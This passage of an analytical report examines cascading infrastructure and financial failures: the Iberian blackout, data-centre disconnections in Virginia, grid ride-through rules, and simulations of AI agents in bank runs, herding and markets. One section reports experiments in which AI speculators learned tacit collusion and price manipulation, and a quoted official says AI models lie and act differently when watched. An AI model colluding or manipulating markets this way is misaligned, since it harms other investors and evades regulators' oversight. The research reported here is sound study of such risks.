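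The commentary describes the 2026 event as thousands of small successes, since the equipment in each building worked as designed. Backup power is a form of the decoupling that Perrow recommended, but here the decoupling caused the disturbance, because so many machines switched to backup power within seconds.

PJM reports a third event, on 17 February 2025, which also removed about 1,500 MW. NERC notes that grid operators have traditionally planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not of so much demand.

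### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigates the Iberian blackout. The panel's 49 experts, from grid operators and regulators, call the blackout Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. They found several interacting causes.

The voltage in Spain had varied significantly since 10:30 that morning. Power had also been swinging back and forth across the grid. The French and Spanish operators calmed these oscillations with an agreed procedure, which also reduced the flow on some lines and so raised the voltage. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand and had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity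 was in use, and there was not enough time to connect the rest.

Many power plants did little to control the voltage. Wind and solar plants in Spain kept a fixed ratio between the power they produced and the reactive power they absorbed. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW. This would raise the voltage even if it was already too high. Some conventional power stations also controlled the voltage less than the rules required, which carried no financial penalty.

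Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could switch themselves off at 435 or 440 kV. A voltage within the grid's limit could therefore be at or near the level at which power plants disconnected.

The collapse then took less than half a minute:

1. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected in Granada. A transformer had tripped, and the grid lost the reactive power that the plants had been absorbing. The voltage rose.
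2. At 12:33:16, 727 MW of solar generation disconnected in Badajoz.
3. One second later, another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces.
4. At 12:33:19, the frequency was falling, and Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of the European grid.
5. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

The first three steps removed 2,010 MW, about 8% of Spain's demand at the time, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW. Small generators, including household solar panels, had also been disconnecting, according to data from one maker of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid.

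Automatic systems cut off customers in both countries to stop the frequency from falling. But when customers disconnect, the lines carry less power and the voltage tends to rise, as it did in Virginia. The defence plans could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. ENTSO-E recommends redesigning them to handle fast voltage changes.

The experts also found that many generators' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. This supports the concern about settings, but it doesn't show that identical settings alone caused the blackout. The same settings might have caused no trouble if the reactors had been in use or if the wind and solar plants had responded to the voltage. Digital Substation calls the blackout a failure of voltage management and "not a technology problem". That is fair in that plants with suitable controls already exist, and ENTSO-E says its remedies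 are technically feasible today.

### Power cuts and services that depend on power

The blackout affected more than 50 million people according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, or 60 million according to *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal* (Pacheco, 2025). Pacheco reports that it disrupted metro networks and other vital services in Spain and Portugal. The failure spread from electricity to transport because metro networks physically depend on the grid.

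Recovery depended mainly on how long the power was off. Portugal restored its supply at 00:22, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain at about 04:00, after more than 15 hours. Batteries that can run a service for an hour or two are little use in a blackout that long, as Italy found in 2003.

All the causes that ENTSO-E lists lie within the electricity system. The blackout disrupted transport and other services, but there is no sign that their failures helped bring down the grid. The back-and-forth collapse in Buldyrev and colleagues' model did not happen here either. However, ENTSO-E's recommendations on restoring power do cover communication, and Italy's failed communications had done harm at that stage.

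### Why Virginia recovered and Spain did not

In both places, disconnection raised the voltage, which made more equipment disconnect. Virginia had better automatic defences against this. Protective devices switched off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power and so raise the voltage. According to Dominion, nearby power plants also automatically absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose. Two reactors came into service within about three and a half minutes of the first wave of disconnections, but Spain's reactors would have needed to respond within seconds.

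Losing demand rather than generation also helped Virginia. PJM had too much power, so it could turn power plants down while its neighbours absorbed the surplus. This fits Brummitt and colleagues' finding that links between similar networks can let them share a shock. In Spain, the voltage was too high and then there was too little power. Cutting demand to relieve the shortage could make the high voltage worse.

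Spain's links to its neighbours disconnected, which protected grids outside Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that a small part of southwest France had a very brief disruption and that the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Within Spain and Portugal, the cascade ended only when the whole grid was down.

Automation let both events happen this fast. After a dip of 50 milliseconds, the voltage would have been normal again before anyone could reach a switch. Under human control, most of the Virginian data centres would probably have stayed on the grid, if their computers could survive the dips. In Spain, people had about two hours to act while the voltage was unstable, but only seconds once power plants began to disconnect. Faster automatic control of the reactors could have helped them, as automation might have in Italy in 2003.

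Fixed protection settings, not AI, triggered the disconnection in Virginia. The devices would have acted the same way whatever work the computers were doing. AI contributed indirectly, because its demand for computing is one reason so many data centres are concentrated there. ENTSO-E does not list AI among the causes of the blackout in Spain.

Even so, Virginia is the clearest real case so far of an automatic response in one sector changing conditions in another. Switching to backup power protected the data centres' computers but disturbed the grid. An AI system could repeat this mistake if its only instruction was to keep a data centre running. Switching at the first sign of trouble costs the owner very little, while a crash can be very expensive, so the system would tend to choose settings that switch early. To choose better settings, it would need to take account of the grid and of what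 other data centres were likely to do.

### Rules for staying connected

Regulators had begun to act before the July 2026 event. On 4 May NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level, "Essential Actions". Replies to an earlier alert, which only made recommendations, had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing loads. In the new alert, NERC asked planners to find out how data centres' backup systems would respond to a disturbance and how quickly the centres' load would return.

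The alert could not require data centres to change anything. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the alert applied to companies already registered with NERC, which had to report on their progress by 3 August. Data centres were not registered, so NERC could reach them only through the grid companies that served them.

Texas went further with ride-through rules that were approved on 9 July and took effect on 1 August. They cover voltage, frequency and how a data centre returns to normal operation, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*. The return matters because thousands of megawatts coming back at once would shock the grid again. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) adds that Texas requires detailed computer models to check whether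 sites can comply.

Texas planners also give owners a reason to share their settings promptly. If a site's settings are in doubt, ERCOT's guidance is to assume that the site will disconnect when the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't reconnect. Every voltage dip in Virginia in 2024 was deeper and longer than that. An owner that can show better performance gets a more favourable assumption.

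FERC issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) on 16 July, six days before the Virginia event. FERC agreed with NERC that the problem was urgent but wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give. It ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

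The first standards mainly concern the conditions that grid companies set for connecting data centres and the technical data they need for their models. They will not set minimum ride-through requirements, which Wharton expects to follow in 2027. Henry reports a proposal to base those requirements on the Texas rules. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the first standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. NERC therefore appears to have met its deadline early.

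PJM decided not to wait for national ride-through rules. In September, PJM (2026) quoted its head of system operations, David Souder, calling such events "unsustainable". On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve PJM's own requirements for sites of 50 MW or more. These would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply (PJM, 2026). PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event.

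PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such load and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. If the same share of the combined load disconnected as in July 2026, the grid would lose more than 15,000 MW. A single line fault would be unlikely to affect so many sites, since they will be spread over a larger area, but the size of the possible loss explains the hurry.

Compliance may take longer than PJM would like. According to the AWS engineer's commentary, some sites need only new settings, but others need changes to the manufacturer's software or a redesign that takes several years. Some existing equipment can't ride through a deep dip at all. PJM and its members moved more slowly with wind and solar plants, whose inverters had also disconnected too easily. They approved voluntary guidelines in 2019, and mandatory standards for these plants came later.

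The 50 MW threshold is another weakness. Twenty sites of 40 MW with the same settings could remove as much demand as one site of 800 MW, yet none would have to comply. A common standard could also give large sites a new shared limit. If every owner met only the minimum, these sites would stay connected during ordinary faults but could still disconnect together when a dip was slightly deeper or longer than the standard covered. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking some sites to tolerate more than the minimum, so that fewer would reach their limits at once.

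## How far machines already make the decisions in finance, energy and logistics

The devices that disconnected equipment in Virginia and Spain followed fixed rules. Companies in finance, energy and logistics also use trained models, which find patterns in past data, and some have begun to use AI agents. The risk that a failure will spread quickly across sectors depends on how many of these systems can act without a person's approval, and on whether their actions feed directly into automated decisions elsewhere.

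### Finance

Trading programs bought and sold shares without human approval long before the crash of May 2010. Lenders use statistical models to score loan applicants, and card companies use them to decide within seconds whether a payment looks fraudulent. Robo-advisers, which manage small investors' savings online, mostly follow formulas that set the mix of shares and bonds. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, report that the EU banks using AI in 2023 relied mainly on decision trees and regression, methods that long predate chatbots. Asset managers used AI mainly to support human decisions.

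AI agents have much less authority than trading programs. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered 196 firms, 105 of which completed the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
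|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, and the last row represents about two firms. At most 9% used agents to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to do so within a year. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). Older programs still execute many orders within limits that staff set in advance, so such policies don't put people in charge of every trade.

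These are shares of firms, not of decisions, and one large bank could matter more than fifty small brokers. The 2% also can't be compared with the 2% in the regulators' 2024 survey (described in The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*), because the survey's figure was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That means 58% of all firms had autonomous agents. In the UK survey, between 46% and 70% of firms had agents that could take at least some actions, depending on how much the last three rows overlap. The gap between 2% and 58% may therefore come mostly from what each survey counts as autonomy.

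Adoption figures also depend on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey in which 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI, compared with about 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey. Across the economy, large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted AI, so a survey with many small firms will find a lower rate.

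Customers mostly use AI for advice. A Fidelity International survey found that 23% of UK retail investors used generative AI to help with investment decisions, according to International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*. Research for the FCA's *The Mills Review*, cited by PwC, found that 16% of UK adults used AI for financial services, mainly to get information. Someone who asks a chatbot about savings accounts still has to move the money themselves. *The Mills Review* expects consumers to have agents that act for them soon. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warns that such agents could move deposits faster and leave banks less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). For now, some banks restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts.

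### When a person has to approve

Decision support, the largest group in the UK survey, covers very different arrangements. A trader may weigh an agent's analysis against other evidence, while a clerk may click "approve" on nearly every proposal, so that the AI system in effect makes the decision. The adoption figures don't distinguish these cases because they show whether a person must approve, not how often that person refuses.

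Even the rate at which staff refuse AI proposals would be hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean good proposals or careless checks. A firm could find out which by planting errors among the proposals. If staff normally refuse 1% of proposals and catch only 30 of 100 planted errors, their approval is a weak safeguard. Workload is another clue, since an employee who approves 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each.

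Checks on AI systems may be weak. 凤凰网 reports that in the UK survey, only 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. DIGIT reports that only about half monitored their AI systems continuously. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that people may come to trust AI too much because it performs well in good times, so their checks could be weakest when conditions change.

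### Energy

Machines have long made the fastest decisions on power grids. Control software adjusts the output of some power stations every few seconds to keep the frequency steady. In Texas and in PJM's area, other software calculates the cheapest combination of generators about every five minutes, and that calculation also sets the price of electricity. This software uses mathematical optimisation, not a trained model, so the same inputs should give the same schedule. Operators supervise the process and can intervene.

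On the power grid, trained models mainly forecast demand, wind and sunshine. The scheduling software uses these forecasts, so a model can affect the grid without controlling any equipment. If a model predicts 5,000 MW of wind power and only 4,000 MW arrives, the operators have to find another 1,000 MW at short notice.

Owners of large batteries often let software forecast prices, submit bids, and charge or discharge the battery within limits they set. The software can also trade in intraday markets, where companies buy and sell power for delivery later the same day. Owners of home batteries are even less involved in individual decisions, because a household signs up once and a company then controls thousands of batteries together. If 100,000 of them each supply 5 kW, they deliver 500 MW in total, as much as a medium-sized power station, and one faulty instruction could stop them all.

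AI assistants for grid engineers have a more limited role. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An engineer might ask in plain English what would happen if demand rose at one point on the grid. The language model plans the steps, conventional engineering software does the calculations, and the assistant checks and explains the results. All six language models tested succeeded on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. This result is evidence of what the technology can do, but it doesn't show how many control rooms use it, because the prototype analyses a simulated grid and doesn't operate any switches.

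General adoption surveys don't fill that gap. Cecchetti and colleagues cite Eurostat figures showing that 13% of EU companies outside finance used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. The figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and they cover companies of every kind. A utility that used AI only to draft letters would count the same as one that let a model bid for power.

### Logistics

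The simplest inventory systems follow a fixed rule, such as ordering 500 units when stock falls below 200. Retailers with many products use trained models to forecast sales and set those numbers, and the software can place the orders automatically. Freight brokers use models to set prices and match loads with lorries, and some have begun to let AI agents answer requests for quotes and book appointments. Routing software plans delivery rounds, but a driver who finds a road closed can usually take another route. At the most automated container ports, scheduling software assigns work to driverless cranes and vehicles, and staff deal with the exceptions.

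How soon a decision takes effect matters as much as who approved it. If inventory software orders ten times too much at midnight and the supplier starts packing at eight, staff have eight hours to cancel the order. A wrong instruction to a crane takes effect immediately but affects a smaller part of the business.

### Where one sector's software feeds another's

A chain that crosses sectors without human involvement needs an automated decision in one sector to be a direct input to an automated decision in another. Several links of this kind exist:

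- **Electricity and computing:** Software at bitcoin mines and some data centres pauses work when the price of electricity is too high.
- **Electricity and transport:** Charging software at depots fills the batteries of electric vans when power is cheap.
- **Payments and warehouses:** A fraud model clears a card payment, and the retailer's system then releases the order for packing.
- **Fuel and freight:** Many US haulage contracts add a surcharge that follows a published diesel price, which changes once a week.
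- **Shipping, energy and trading:** Trading programs use ships' positions and power stations' output to predict the prices of oil, gas and electricity.

The protective equipment in Virginia's data centres is another such link, since it responds to the grid's voltage.

Most of these links carry a number, such as a price, to a program that follows a fixed rule. They differ in whether the program's response affects what it reacted to. A trading program that reads a tanker's position doesn't move the tanker. Its trades may change the price of gas, which may lead the cargo's owner to send it to another country, but people usually make that decision, and the voyage takes days or weeks. A fraud model that wrongly refused every card would quickly leave warehouses without orders, but the lack of orders would not make the model refuse more cards. Computers that react to the price of electricity do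 change that price, so a fast loop is possible.

### Bitcoin mines that follow the price of electricity

Suppose a grid has 50,500 MW of generation available at $40 per MWh, plus emergency generators that cost $2,000 per MWh. Demand is 50,000 MW, including 2,000 MW from bitcoin mines. The mines earn about $100 from each MWh, so their software pauses them when the price is above $100 and restarts them when it is below. The grid sets a new price every five minutes. At 18:01 a 1,000 MW power station fails, leaving 49,500 MW of the $40 generation.

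| Time | What happens | Demand | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:01 | The power station fails, and batteries and other reserves fill the gap within seconds | 50,000 MW | $40 |
| 18:05 | The scheduling software calls on emergency generators | 50,000 MW | $2,000 |
| 18:06 | The mines pause | 48,000 MW | $2,000 |
| 18:10 | The grid no longer needs the emergency generators | 48,000 MW | $40 |
| 18:11 | The mines restart | 50,000 MW | $40 |
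| 18:15 | The grid needs the emergency generators again | 50,000 MW | $2,000 |

The grid needed only 500 MW less demand, but the mines shut off all 2,000 MW because they reacted to the same price. They then all came back online at once and recreated the shortage, a cycle that does not require AI.

Simple changes would break the loop. If the miners told the scheduling software in advance that they would stop at $100, it could pause just 500 MW, and the price would settle at $100. Batteries would also reduce the price swings, since their owners profit from charging at $40 and selling at $2,000. Operators would have several minutes in each cycle to notice the pattern and keep the emergency generators running.

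Data centres that run AI are less likely to react this way. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1 kilowatt with its cooling, it earns $2,000 per MWh, so its owner has little reason to stop it when electricity costs $100 per MWh. Some training work can wait, but the owner would want to be paid well for the delay.

A failure spreads more slowly once it leaves electricity and computing. If some of the paused computers were planning the next day's parcel routes, a five-minute interruption would hardly matter, because the vans don't leave until morning. A power company that had to buy 1,000 MW at $2,000 per MWh for five minutes would owe about $167,000, and the bill would normally arrive days later. In Texas, the bills ruined companies because the price stayed at $9,000 per MWh for days.

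A large power failure could hit finance much sooner. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that if an AI system running a power grid failed, it could quickly cause a financial crisis by paralysing payments and trading. But the crisis would spread because finance physically depends on electricity, not because one sector's software reacted to another's.

### Data centres built with borrowed money

Borrowing to build data centres links bond markets to the power supply, regardless of what the software decides. If a developer borrows $2 billion at 6% interest to build a data centre, planning to repay the loan from rent, and the grid connection comes a year late, it owes $120 million in interest for that year with no tenant paying rent. Conversely, if investors stop lending and developers cancel projects, a utility that has built power lines for them has fewer customers to pay for those lines.

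The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the largest technology companies that build data centres, will issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report. This is more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reported about $450 billion of AI debt by the start of October, which presumably includes other borrowers and other kinds of debt. When the Bank also counted leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, it put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

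According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), much of the debt runs for more than ten years, but a data centre may lose value sooner if it can't house the latest chips. The Bank also warns that shortages of grid connections could limit construction, and that technology companies and utilities may now lose value together in a crisis. An investor who holds bonds from both may therefore be less diversified than they seem.

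Bank staff tested a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's profits and US shares fall by 45% over six quarters. UK output falls by 2.2%, about half of it because of higher borrowing costs for companies. UK banks had withstood economic damage on this scale in earlier stress tests. A decline over six quarters would also leave much more time to react than grid operators had in Spain or Virginia. Automated selling could speed up the fall in share and bond prices, but half-built data centres and unpaid loans would be a problem even if people made every trade.

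The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The Bank expects these connections to make stress more likely to spread from one area to another. Up to November, however, it had seen only limited spillovers between markets, despite large swings in AI companies' expected earnings.

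## Experiments with AI agents in markets and supply chains

Few firms let AI agents act largely on their own, so past crises offer almost no evidence about how large groups of them would behave. Researchers have instead put agents into simulated banks, markets and supply chains. In some simulations the agents caused unintended failures, while in others they were steadier than people.

### Bank runs

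A bank run can destroy a bank that could have paid everyone if they had waited. Suppose 15 depositors each have €100 in a bank that holds €300 in cash and loans that will repay €1,400. If they all wait, the bank has €1,700 and can repay them with interest. If they all withdraw now, it has to sell the loans early at, say, 70% of their value, which raises €980. Together with the cash, that pays 12 depositors in full and leaves €80 for the other three. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw therefore has a good reason to withdraw before them.

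*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes a simulated bank with 15 language models as depositors. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor states a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether it withdraws or stays. The depositors know the bank's position one round earlier, but they can't communicate or see what any individual depositor did. The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal or if its debts exceed its assets. In a second simulation, a borrower owes money to eight lenders whose loans fall due in four waves, and each lender can demand repayment or wait another round.

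The researchers tested seven models and ran each setting five times per model. The same model played every role in a run. When the agents had no way to commit to staying, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs and the borrower defaulted in 29. In 26 of those defaults, the borrower ran out of money or became insolvent before its first investments had paid out.

Fu and colleagues then let agents make promises, which the simulation enforced, and tried three ways of arranging them.

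| How depositors or lenders could commit | Bank failures | Borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No way to commit | 77% | 83% |
| The bank or borrower pays them to stay | 46% | 49% |
| The bank or borrower asks them to stay, without payment | 29% | 37% |
| They form their own coalition | 26% | 43% |

Payment helped least because the bank offered it sparingly, since any money it promised added to its debts. Early commitments by the agents mattered more. When agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. An agent that could see a large committed total had less reason to worry about what the others would do.

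Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. In runs without any promises, DeepSeek's bank survived all five times, while the banks of four other models failed every time. With coalitions, all nine remaining bank failures occurred in runs that used one of two GPT models. DeepSeek was steady as a depositor, but in lending its borrower defaulted in every run without promises. Since each run used a single model, the experiment can't show whether a mixed group would be safer.

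Fu and colleagues chose the amounts so that the bank could survive if depositors cooperated but might well fail if they didn't, so the failure rates are not forecasts. They also had no human depositors for comparison, and many real savers have deposit insurance, which removes most of their reason to run. The benefit of early promises is the more useful result because it also appeared under easier and harder financial conditions.

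The type of AI also affects the outcome. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared language models with simpler programs that learn by trial and error. Both played investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. When the fund could default, the simpler programs withdrew far too often. Suppose staying pays €120 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while leaving always pays €100. Staying pays €108 on average, but a program that loses everything on an early attempt may stop trying it and never learn that it is the better choice.

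The language models worked out the average and avoided this mistake. They had trouble when the best choice depended on what the other investors would do. Copies of a model with identical instructions made different guesses about one another, so some withdrew and others stayed. They coordinated better when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. This result is more reassuring than the failures Fu and colleagues found, but the depositors in Fu's study also had to react over repeated rounds to a bank that was already weakening.

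### Herding and shared information

Herding is a common fear about AI in finance. In the narrow sense, an investor herds by ignoring private information and copying the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that AI agents do this less than people.

Researchers used AI agents to repeat a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each trader received a private hint about the value and could see earlier trades. The AI agents traded on their own hints 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. About 20% of the professionals' decisions were part of an information cascade, in which traders act on what others have done instead of on their own hints. The figure was at most 9% for the AI agents, and in those cases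 they traded against the trend.

The agents relied on their own hints even when earlier trades contained better information, which sometimes cost them money. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad news, the agents made very few rational decisions. The four models in the study, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are now old. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested language models in a laboratory market with six traders and 50 periods. The models behaved very differently from one another, so a result from a few models may not apply to others.

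In the broader sense, investors herd whenever they all do the same thing at the same time, even if nobody copies anybody. Suppose 100 traders each have a separate hint that is right 70% of the time, and the asset is worth buying. If they all follow their own hints, about 70 buy and 30 sell. If they all rely on one equally reliable news report, there is a 30% chance that all 100 sell. AI agents that trust their own reading of the news can still herd in this way if they all read the same news the same way. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this danger, so their findings don't conflict with warnings about many investors using the same model.

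In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, a fake headline made 400 agents crash a market. This is an example of this broader kind of herding, because the agents sold together without needing to watch one another. Wang and Saxena tested three models from different companies, and all three also sold everything after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

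A crisis might also change how agents behave. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment had yet tested whether AI agents rely more on the crowd when markets are under stress. Hansen and Lee's comparison therefore doesn't show how agents would behave in a crisis, the case that matters most for financial stability.

### How many independent advisers there are

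Research suggests that different AI models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them cancels out fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Wang and Saxena cite a study of ten AI forecasters in a prediction market that together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Another study they cite found that more capable models act more alike, so the problem may grow as models improve.

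A figure such as 1.4 is an effective number. It answers the question of how many fully independent advisers would produce an average opinion that varies as much as the average of the real ones. For N advisers whose opinions have an average correlation of r, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective number of advisers is N when their opinions are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 1 when they all have the same opinion (r = 1). In between, adding advisers soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about 2.

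Kohli used this formula for AI investment advice and needed three numbers to estimate r. The first is the chance that two random clients use the same AI company. It is about 0.66, because a single company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. The second is the share of the variation in the models' opinions that is common to all of them, which Kohli took from another study as 0.48. The third is the share of each opinion that depends on the individual client, which Kohli set at 0.4. These give

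r = (1 − 0.4) × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

and an effective number of about 2.0, however many millions of clients there are.

If no company had a significant share of clients, the 0.66 would fall to almost zero, but the effective number would rise only to 3.5 because the models would still have much in common. The least certain input is how much of each opinion depends on the client. If that share were 80%, the effective number would be about 6. An AI adviser that takes proper account of a client's age, debts and plans might therefore make opinions more independent than a larger choice of AI companies would.

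### Changing the models or changing the rules

In Kohli's simulation, having so few independent opinions made almost no difference to sales across the whole market, although it might be expected to make crashes worse. This was because opinions mainly moved money from one share to another. An agent that rated one company poorly sold that company's shares and bought a rival's.

The market-wide selling came from automatic rules for limiting risk. Half the simulated agents cut their clients' holdings when prices became more volatile. Three in ten had a rule to halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. Prices fell further when many agents followed such rules on the same day, as with portfolio insurance in 1987.

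Kohli measured the damage as the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trades in the worst 1% of periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, this fall was at least 1.4%. The table compares several ways of reducing it.

| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten AI companies of equal size | No measurable change |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| A limit on agents' share of trading on busy days | −35% |
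| Risk rules with different settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

The trading limit works like a partial circuit breaker. Once agents' combined trades exceed 20% of a normal day's volume, it caps them at 10%. Used alone, the limit took effect on about 15% of days, which would be a serious nuisance. Combined with the other two changes, it took effect on fewer than 1% of days. Together, the three changes had no measurable cost for clients and cut the fall by 59–70% under each of 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Varied settings help here for the same reason as in the earlier example of generators on a power grid.

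Having more AI companies did help when only one company's model went wrong. Kohli gave agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when the information reached only the dominant company's clients, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the clients of one of ten equal companies. When the false information reached every model, the number of companies made almost no difference.

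Kohli also added the agents to records of real crises. With 10% of the market, they would have deepened the crash of early 2020 by almost nine percentage points, from about 40% to 48%. In the slower crisis of 2008, they would have slightly raised the lowest point, because they sold early and started buying again before the bottom. As in the flash crash, fast selling did the most harm when prices were already falling quickly.

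This is one author's simulation, and its agents follow equations and are not language models. It includes only 20 large US shares and no investors who study the agents and trade against them. The finding about opinions also depends on the agents normally using opinions to choose between shares. If bad news led AI advisers to tell their clients to leave the stock market altogether, shared opinions could directly cause market-wide selling. The test with false information supports this possibility, as do Wang and Saxena's agents, which sold everything.

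The two studies agree more closely on remedies. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents whose AI model sold when prices fell deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, but strict loss limits outside the model removed the effect. They also examined 15 published designs for trading agents, and none included a way to stop trading without waiting for the AI model to respond.

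### Speculators that learn to manipulate prices

Some trading agents could do harm by cooperating with each other. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which AI speculators learned to act like a cartel, although they never communicated and nobody told them to cooperate. Each speculator keeps a table of how much profit each action has earned in each situation. It usually chooses the best action so far and occasionally tries another.

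Speculators with good information compete away much of their profit, because their trades quickly move the price towards the true value. In the experiments, the AI speculators learned to trade less aggressively and earn more. When prices contained little random noise, they learned that an aggressive trade would move the price too far and provoke the others to trade aggressively in return. When there was a lot of noise, they held back because a few unlucky losses had taught them to avoid aggressive trades, much as early losses made the simpler programs of Anand and colleagues leave the mutual fund.

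Dou, Goldstein and Ji then gave the algorithms some ability to plan ahead. When an asset's true value rose, the algorithms bought together and pushed the price above that value. This attracted investors who buy when prices rise, and the algorithms sold to them before the price fell back. The simulated market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* also has arbitrageurs, but they have limited means to correct the price. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents the work as a warning about coordination among well-informed AI speculators.

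The sudden fall at the end of this kind of bubble would make prices more volatile, which could trigger the automatic risk rules in Kohli's simulation and set off further sales. Neither study tested this combination. More varied AI models might prevent such a cartel from forming, but rules against it are harder to write because, as Goldstein points out, regulators investigating collusion usually look for communication or intent, and these algorithms showed neither.

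Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know that they are in a laboratory. This argument is reasonable for programs that consist of a table of numbers, although a real market has many more kinds of trader than the simulated one. It is less convincing for language models. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they did and behave differently when watched (信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026)).

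### Orders in a supply chain

In a supply chain, small changes in what customers buy can turn into large swings in what factories produce, which is called the bullwhip effect. Suppose a shop's weekly sales alternate between 9 and 15 boxes. If the shop orders 24 boxes every second week, it buys as much as it sells, but its supplier receives weekly orders of 24, 0, 24 and 0, whose variance is 16 times that of the shop's sales. If the supplier also orders in large batches, the swings grow again. Human players of supply-chain games reliably produce this effect.

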